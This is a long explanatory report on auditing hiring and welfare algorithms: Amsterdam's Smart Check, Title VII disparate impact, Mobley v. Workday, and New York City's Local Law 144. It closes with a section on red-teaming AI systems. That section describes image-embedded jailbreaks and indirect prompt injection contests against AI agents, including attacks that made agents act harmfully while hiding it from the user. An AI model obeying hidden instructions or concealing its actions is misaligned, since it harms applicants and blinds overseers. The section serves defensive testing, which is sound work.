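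To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications. The gap on the city's measure almost disappeared, but the gap in precision grew. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

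The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged too many people, which Lighthouse Reports traced to the training data. Over half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The journalists could not explain why the bias had reversed.

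Chance may explain part of the gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 146 were wrongly flagged. A two-proportion test on those numbers gives a z of about 1.7, below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The real numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size could easily produce a worrying gap without establishing that the model was biased.

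The city's account is more favourable than the journalists'. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive and reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison to show which account was right.

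In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. Staff had wanted about another year to test and refine the algorithm, but the council agreed to stop.

Certainty is an impossible standard because no sample can rule out every difference between every pair of groups. The caseworkers would have failed it too, and the city went back to their process although its own analysis had found it biased. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, gave a better reason for stopping, arguing that the city had not shown the model to be necessary or useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

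Welfare recipients had little influence on the criterion. An advisory council that included some of them persuaded the city to remove age from the model, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Elected councillors learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin. An auditor who recorded only that the model met the city's criterion would have missed the dispute over whether the city should score applicants at all.

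### How the law handles the choice

American employment law does not adopt any of these criteria as its test of discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, sex, religion and national origin, recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group. A claim of disparate impact proceeds in three steps:

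1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disproportionate harm. Here, the impact ratio and significance tests can serve as evidence.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with *business necessity*. For the scoring tool, that would mean evidence that high scorers do the job better.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a *less discriminatory alternative* would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

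A fairness auditor can test the third step by comparing versions of the scoring tool. Suppose one version finds 70% of the good candidates and has an impact ratio of 0.75, while another finds 69% and has a ratio of 0.90. The employer would struggle to explain why it needs the first version. An auditor who tests only the version on sale would miss the alternative.

The two kinds of discrimination can also conflict. The employer could equalise selection rates by setting the pass mark at 70 for men and 66 for women, but Title VII prohibits different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. An American employer therefore cannot use the group-specific cut-offs that solve Chouldechova's mathematical problem. Removing a question that disadvantages women and has nothing to do with the job is much safer.

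European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, a test close to the question de Zwart raised about Smart Check. Eindhoven University of Technology's report *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that discrimination can really be determined only after it has occurred, and that it is better to address its deeper causes than to optimise a model afterwards.

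An executive order of April 2025 directed US federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC has sent its proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In October 2026 it also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and agencies cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. An employer that stops checking for disparate impact because federal enforcement has weakened therefore risks a lawsuit.

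### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring tools is one of these private lawsuits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (June 2026) that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company.

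The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. The applicants want to represent nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday says these classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. On 10 November 2026, the company opposed the classes and asked the court to break up the existing group for age claims. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

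Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments from its court filings. The company describes itself as a vendor that made none of the decisions, much as the credit agency SCHUFA did in Europe. It says that each customer switches on and configures the three disputed features, and that two companies built them and trained them on different data. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined the age claim.

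Some of these arguments depend on missing records. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company had to hand over contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. An auditor needs applicants' ages to calculate a selection rate for people over 40, and logs of which applications each feature scored to separate that feature's effect from the recruiters' decisions.

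Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most applications fail anyway. If employers without the features rejected 90% of older applicants and employers with them rejected 95%, applicants would still report mostly rejections from both. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for older and younger applicants at each kind of employer, adjusted for differences in jobs and applicants.

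## Publishing fairness results: New York City's hiring law and other schemes

New York City makes some employers publish the kind of figures that the applicants suing Workday lack. The City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded, describes Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

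The law relies on disclosure and does not require good results. The theory is that applicants will avoid employers with poor figures, so employers will want better tools.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the department that enforces the law limits this to employers that do one of the following:

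- rely on the output alone;
- give it more weight than any other criterion;
- use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer that interviews everyone who scores 70 or more relies on the score alone, so the law covers its use of the scoring tool. Another employer might combine the same tool's score with a skills test and a recruiter's rating. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, even though the score then affects the result almost as much.

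The computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of people who work under the law, points out that this exempts a formula whose weights someone set by hand, even if they intended to discriminate.

The rules also exempt software that only converts or transcribes text, such as a tool that turns a PDF résumé into text. The CV converter that drops employers would therefore need no audit of its own. If it damaged women's files more often than men's, the scoring tool's results might still show a gap, but the published table would not show that the converter caused it.

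The law also does not cover tools that search a résumé database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

### What employers have to publish

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which compares that rate with the highest group's. The auditor does this for sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined, so the table can show a problem that affects only Black women. The calculations do not cover age or disability. The groups come from the federal workforce report that the EEOC voted in December 2026 to end, so the city may eventually have to define its own.

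The rules include a sample audit of a résumé-screening tool. The tool advanced 48% of 1,390 men and 47% of 1,181 women, a ratio of 0.98. Only one of the 14 combined groups, Native American or Alaska Native women, had a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79. The tool advanced seven of the 17 women in that group, and advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the sample, those 17 women make up 0.7%, so the auditor could leave the only ratio below 0.8 out of the table. The employer would still have to publish the number of applicants in the group, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding it, so a reader could calculate the ratio. Omitting it is defensible because a ratio based on 17 people is weak evidence about the tool, but the rule repeatedly affects the same groups. Wright and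 colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of ratios from published audits for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

The sample also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. The summary must include this number. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), prohibits auditors from estimating race or sex from other information. This avoids errors from guessing by surname and address, but if most applicants decline to answer, the ratio describes only the minority who answered.

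Publishing counts as well as ratios lets readers check the arithmetic and find discrepancies like the one in the city's own sample. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool advanced 204, for a ratio of 0.97. In the table that combines race and sex, Hispanic men and women total only 395, of whom the tool advanced 172, which would give a ratio of 0.84.

The auditor must normally use records of real applicants. Several employers can share one audit of the same tool, even if the jobs they're filling aren't similar, provided each contributes its own records or has never used the tool before. Suppose one employer's tool advances 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women, while another's advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Their combined ratio is 0.94, and both may post it, although the second employer's own ratio is 0.5.

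If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, but the department hasn't defined "statistically significant" or said what makes test data acceptable. Auditors can also limit the records to one region or period. The summary must disclose the source of the data, and the department says the summary should explain any such limit.

Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool whatever the result. In the city's second sample, which covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. That ratio would not breach the law, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

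Applicants who live in the city must receive at least ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available. The rules don't require employers to provide an alternative, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out. An applicant who objects to the scoring tool may therefore be able to avoid it only by not applying.

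### How the median can hide a gap

For tools that give scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio compares these shares. It doesn't use the employer's pass mark, so two groups can look equal even when one gets most of the interviews.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer interviews only the 100 with the highest scores:

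| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Scored above the median | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Interviewed | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) | 0.25 |

This can happen when group A's scores are more spread out, with more people at both the top and the bottom. The published ratio would be perfect, but people in group B would have a quarter of group A's chance of an interview.

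Less extreme cases are a problem too. In the hiring round where the scoring tool advanced 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women, half of each sex could have scored above the median. The employer would then publish a ratio of 1.0, although the ratio at its pass mark was 0.75.

The median can also exaggerate a gap. If 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women score above it, the ratio is 0.67. But if the employer rejects only the 100 lowest-scoring applicants, and 50 of them are men and 50 are women, men and women advance at the same rate.

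The median does give a common point of comparison to a vendor's customers, who may all use different pass marks. But the rules set only minimum requirements, so an auditor can also report the selection rates at each employer's actual pass mark. A careful auditor would, because that mark determines who gets an interview.

### How many employers have published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a dedicated job seeker might. After the researchers checked the students' results and wrote to the employers, they had audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 employers had published both.

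| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study can't show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might use one in a way that the law doesn't cover, or might have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't find. Employers with no posted notice might have emailed it to applicants, and the students didn't submit applications. Others might have broken the law, for example by using a covered tool without having heard of the law, or by keeping an unfavourable audit private.

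Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because each employer decides whether its own tool is covered and doesn't have to explain its decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it complied by not using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, refers to the 391 as "covered" employers. That wording treats the 5% as a compliance rate, which nobody can calculate, according to the original study. The study's sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

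The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, since some used their vendor's report. Of the 386 impact ratios in these reports, only nine were below 0.8. That is surprisingly few, because small groups often fall below 0.8 by chance even when a tool treats everyone alike. Leaving out the smallest groups and pooling data from many employers would partly explain the low number.

Selective publication could explain more. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. *Null Compliance* reports that, according to people in the audit industry, many if not most of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms said they had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. At least one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using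 the tool in the city.

These accounts come from a few people, and auditors may benefit if others believe that bias is common. But the accounts fit the published figures better than the idea that almost every hiring tool passes. Suppose auditors test 100 tools and 40 have no ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 35 of those 40 audits but only five of the other 60, the public sees 40 audits, and 88% of them have no ratio below 0.8.

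Groves and colleagues also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, partly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction, but the vendor often holds the model and the records.

### How the city has enforced the law

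The law allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The department has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue to put education first.

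A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law. Applicants who receive no notice have the most reason to complain, but they may never learn that a tool scored them.

The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department's enforcement was ineffective. According to DLA Piper, when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

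The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting of results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review covered only companies that had at least partly tried to comply. It can't show how many others should have published audits but didn't. The 17 potential problems may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company could have had several, and some may not be violations, since nobody had investigated them fully.

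The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources limited what it could do beyond answering complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits of this kind, report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints, consult the technology office and check that employers renew their audits every year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

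The refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints does little for applicants who don't know they have grounds to complain. Sources disagree about whether the department could do more under the present law. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The law doesn't mention complaints, and it lets the city's lawyers bring any court action needed to correct a violation. The department also reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints, so it can do at least some proactive work.

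The department became more active overall in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner, and that Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In February the department sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies as part of a campaign against predatory practices (*DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers*, 2026). By October, Levine had set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

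All this makes enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but it doesn't show that the department has fined anyone under it. In August 2026 the department's web page on the law still had only the rules and answers from 2023 for employers.

### What other states require

Two other states have passed laws on AI in hiring without copying New York's published audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) compares them:

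| | New York City | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Enforced since July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2027 |
| Independent bias audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Published results | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Notice that the employer uses AI | Required | Required | Required |
| How the law treats biased results | No consequence under this law | Prohibits AI use that has a discriminatory effect | Using a tool is no defence to a discrimination claim |

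Illinois also prohibits employers from using postcodes as a proxy for race or other protected characteristics. The state drafted detailed rules on what employers must tell people but had postponed them by 16 June 2026.

Connecticut's notice will have to name the tool and describe its purpose, the personal data it uses and where the data come from. Earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers explain the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. The rejected woman would learn from the notice which product had scored her, but not that it had missed an employer listed on her CV.

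Connecticut gives employers a reason to test their tools, because courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone alleges discrimination. New York City offers no comparable benefit to an employer that publishes an audit.

Colorado passed a law against algorithmic bias in insurance in 2021, a few months before New York City passed its hiring law. Rules for life insurers under the Colorado law took effect in November 2023. Groves and colleagues note that Colorado doesn't require independent audits of insurers' systems.

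### The case for and against publication

Supporters of publication want applicants to be able to compare employers, but so far this has hardly been possible. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and the Cornell students often ran out of time after searching many pages of an employer's website. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a clear report wouldn't show whether a human recruiter would have treated the applicant better, because employers don't have to publish the selection rates of recruiters who work without a tool.

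Researchers, journalists and lawyers are more likely to benefit. If an employer's ratio for Black women is 0.6, a rejected applicant's lawyer has a reason to ask for the underlying records. In the Workday case, figures like these could have shown early which features scored applicants and how applicants of different races fared. However, New York's tables would not have helped with the claims about age.

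Publication might also put pressure on companies to improve. The three companies named in *Gender Shades* reduced their products' errors after researchers published them. But those researchers chose which products to test and published the results whether the companies liked them or not. In New York City, employers decide whether the law covers their tools, and those that illegally withhold bad results have so far run little risk. *Null Compliance* concludes that nobody can tell from the published audits whether the law has reduced discrimination.

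Employers' main objection is that publication helps people sue them. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* warns that results suggesting a disparate impact could lead to discrimination claims. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 may therefore find it cheaper to risk the fine than to post the audit.

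This is a good argument against the present arrangement, but a weaker one against publication itself. An employer whose tool has a large unexplained gap perhaps ought to face questions about it. If the fear of lawsuits keeps most of the bad results hidden, lawmakers could protect employers that publish promptly and fix the problem, or at least let courts count the testing in their favour, as Connecticut will. They could also require every employer that uses a hiring tool to send the city either its audit or a short explanation of why the law doesn't apply. The department would then know which employers had sent nothing and could check a random sample of the explanations.

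Companies that publish figures may also be tempted to improve the number without improving the tool. A vendor could choose a favourable period, pool its customers' records until the gaps average out, or recommend that employers give the score slightly less weight so that the law no longer applies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law lets auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Tighter rules would remove some of these opportunities. For instance, the city could require results for each employer alongside the pooled ones.

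An accurate impact ratio can still be misleading. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Applied and Filtered* examined the steps between registration and hiring and found impact ratios of 0.79 for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs, as well as pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. The paper argues that an audit under New York's law would have missed these gaps. That is only partly fair, because an audit of a shortlisting tool in New York would use shortlisting rates, not the number of people hired. But the city doesn't require separate results by salary or working hours, so a good overall ratio could still hide similar gaps.

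In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues studied the documents produced under the law. *Applied and Filtered* summarises an analysis of 116 public audits as finding them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias". Auditors have reached similar conclusions from their own work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe building software at the firm Eticas.ai to carry out the city's audits, and identify problems with the impact ratio, data reliability and the range of groups covered.

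An incomplete audit can do harm if readers treat it as proof that a tool is fair. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found this danger in five audits of software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. All five could count as complying with the relevant standard, although they left out details needed to verify their claims and set no limits on when laboratories should use the software. Laboratories still cite compliance with the standard to persuade judges that their results are reliable. An employer could use a posted bias audit in the same way, even though Local Law 144 does not require the tool to pass.

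A fuller report would make this harder. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every published audit should contain, beginning with exactly what the auditor compared. In each of the paper's cases, the published rate and another figure the auditor had already calculated supported opposite conclusions. Publishing both would have taken almost no extra work. For the scoring tool, the most useful additions would be the selection rates at the employer's pass mark, the uncertainty around each ratio, and results for each type of job.

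## Red-team testing: its scope, its conduct and what its results show

The impact ratios that New York employers publish describe applicants who used the tools as intended. A red team attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to find out what happens when someone uses it in unintended ways. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy, and computer security specialists adopted it long before anyone applied it to AI.

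AI red teams look for harm that ordinary users run into by accident, as well as for break-ins. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team plays such users, including a bereaved person who turns to a chatbot for advice.

### How red-teaming differs from benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare models. Someone has to write the questions in advance, so a benchmark measures only harms that people already know about. Red-teaming takes much more human effort, but testers can fit it to a particular product and can find new kinds of harm. For example, to explore how a criminal might use a persuasive model, Microsoft's team connected one to speech software and built a demonstration of an automated spoken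 scam.

In a *penetration test*, security specialists try to break into a network or an application and report the weaknesses they exploited. Red-teaming an AI system can include such a test. A penetration tester hired to examine the scoring tool would try to reach the database of applications. A red-team engineer might do the same, but would also try to get a high score for a weak CV, which doesn't require breaking in.

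A red team can supply evidence for an audit, which also needs criteria and a conclusion. If a criterion is "No instruction hidden in a CV changes the score", one successful attack proves that the tool fails it, but even a thousand unsuccessful attacks don't prove that the tool meets it.

Companies have used the term "red-teaming" loosely. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent industry exercises and the research on them. They found it unclear what AI red-teaming meant, what role it could play in regulation, and how it related to the older practice in cybersecurity. They thought it could be valuable, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". They also wrote a list of questions to help people plan exercises. A year later, Microsoft's team still listed standard ways of communicating methods and findings among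 the field's open questions. A buyer therefore learns very little from the statement "We red-teamed this product" unless the vendor adds who attacked what, for how long, with what access, and what counted as a failure.

### What a red team covers

Suppose the vendor turns its scoring tool into a recruiting assistant, with a language model that reads CVs, searches the applicant database, writes to candidates and books interviews. A red team could attack the model alone, the whole product with its tools and data, or the people who work with it, such as the recruiters who approve its emails.

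| Kind of failure | Example with the recruiting assistant |
|---|---|
| Security flaw | An outsider obtains other applicants' files |
| Harmful output | The assistant gives dangerous advice to a candidate who writes in distress |
| Misuse | A dishonest recruiter has it write fake job offers that collect personal data |
| Unintended behaviour | Told to fill ten interview slots, it cancels other people's meetings to make room |

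Testing only the model can overstate or understate a product's risks. A filter in the product may stop an attack that works on the model, and the product may have weaknesses that the model lacks. In one Microsoft operation, an outdated component of a video-processing application could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The product team updated the component and cut off its access to the network. In another operation, the testers combined several weaknesses in a product to extract private user data.

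The testers also have to decide whose behaviour to imitate. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful message is probably worse when the assistant produces it for an ordinary applicant than when it produces the same message for an attacker. They note that most safety research nevertheless assumes a hostile user.

Without the owners' agreement, red teams usually don't test other companies' systems, access real people's data or do anything that could shut down a live service. They rarely measure how often a product makes ordinary mistakes, which is a decision auditor's job, and they don't normally decide whether an employer should use the product. At Microsoft, the product teams make the repairs, not the red team.

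The boundary with bias detection is less clear. Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without specifying their sex, and labelled 50 images for each prompt by hand. Fifty images are enough to show a strong stereotype, but the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points.

### Running an exercise

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For the recruiting assistant, the worst outcome might be a leak of 20,000 applicants' files. The team then describes the attacker it will imitate. An applicant can upload a CV and reply to emails, a recruiter can log in, and a former engineer might know how the whole product works. If the assistant resists attacks by applicants, that is little evidence that it would resist an attack by the engineer.

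Before testing starts, the owner gives written permission that lists the systems, dates, testers and forbidden actions, and identifies someone who can stop the test at any hour. Without permission, much of this work could be a crime. The vendor can give permission only for its own systems, so if the assistant sends email through another company's servers, the team needs that company's agreement too. The limits should also cover what testers do after an attack succeeds. For example, a tester who reaches a real applicant's file might have to stop, record how it happened and leave the contents unread.

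The team should work in an isolated copy of the product, with invented applicants, dummy mailboxes and no internet access. A successful attack on the live version could send rejection emails to real people.

People usually make the first attempts by hand. Once they find something promising, software can produce variations and repeat each one many times, because the model may respond differently each time. Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT for this after it had too many products to test entirely by hand. It can also use another AI model to score the responses. This works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less well in specialised fields such as medicine, where Microsoft's team relies on human experts.

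Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Much academic research uses attacks that need full access to a model's internals, which most commercial products don't provide. Microsoft's testers prefer simple attacks because real attackers are more likely to use them.

For each failure, the team records the exact input and output, the version and settings, and the number of attempts it made. It then rates the severity. A low success rate shouldn't reduce this rating much unless something stops the attacker from trying again. Suppose one attack reveals an applicant's phone number in one of every three attempts, while another releases the whole database once in 400. An attacker who tries the second attack once a minute has a 63% chance of getting the database in under seven hours.

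The team first reports the failures privately to the vendor, so that criminals can't use them before the vendor fixes them. If the weakness is in a model that other companies also use, the vendor should tell the model's developer. The testers and the vendor can agree in advance when the testers may publish, since otherwise a vendor could keep a serious flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

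After the repair, the team repeats the attack. Suppose it worked in six of 20 attempts before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards. If the true rate were still 30%, the chance of 20 failures would be less than one in a thousand, so the repair almost certainly helped. But if the repair had only cut the rate to 5%, the team would still see no successes about 36% of the time, so more attempts would show more clearly whether the attack can still work.

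Like the retest of the CV converter, this one should include new examples and ordinary tasks. A filter against hidden instructions might start rejecting CVs from security specialists who describe attacks they have investigated. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair for its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect such work ever to make a system completely secure. They aim to make a successful attack require more resources than it is worth to the attacker.

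### What the largest exercises have found

By October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Its report describes five of these operations. In one, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. A text-only test would have made the model look much safer than it was. Microsoft also tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It had done the later stages of their training only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Microsoft chose which cases to describe, so they are useful for learning what kinds of failure exist but not for estimating how common those failures are.

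Public competitions are another source of data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest run by the company Gray Swan AI and sponsored by several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. In one setting, an attacker tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. AI judges assessed each attempt, human experts heard appeals, and successful attackers shared $171,800 in prizes.

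The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules. All 22 models failed repeatedly. Attacks worked in 5.7% of sessions when the attacker talked to the agent directly, but in 27.1% when the attacker hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as a web page or a document. The recruiting assistant would be exposed to the second kind of attack whenever it read a CV, because CVs come from strangers, who could hide instructions in them.

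Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the others too, so several products could fail in the same way at once. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack. The organisers later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per target behaviour, the attacks succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, they succeeded for nearly all the behaviours on most models. Because these attacks had already proved effective, the figures probably overstate how quickly someone starting from nothing would succeed, but they are a better guide to the danger once working attacks circulate.

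*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a later contest that used only hidden instructions. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks again succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

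These results are especially relevant to human review because the attack had to be hidden. If the recruiting assistant sent an applicant's file to a stranger and then reported that it had booked three interviews, a recruiter who read only that report would have no reason to investigate. The recruiter would need a log of the assistant's actions to discover this.

### How to read an attack success rate

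An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the failure the team is testing for. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
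| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At the rates in the 2026 contest, an attacker would need about eight attempts to have an even chance of succeeding against the weakest model and 139 against the strongest. That difference matters if the employer blocks an applicant after 20 suspicious uploads, but much less if the attacker can create new accounts and automate the attempts.

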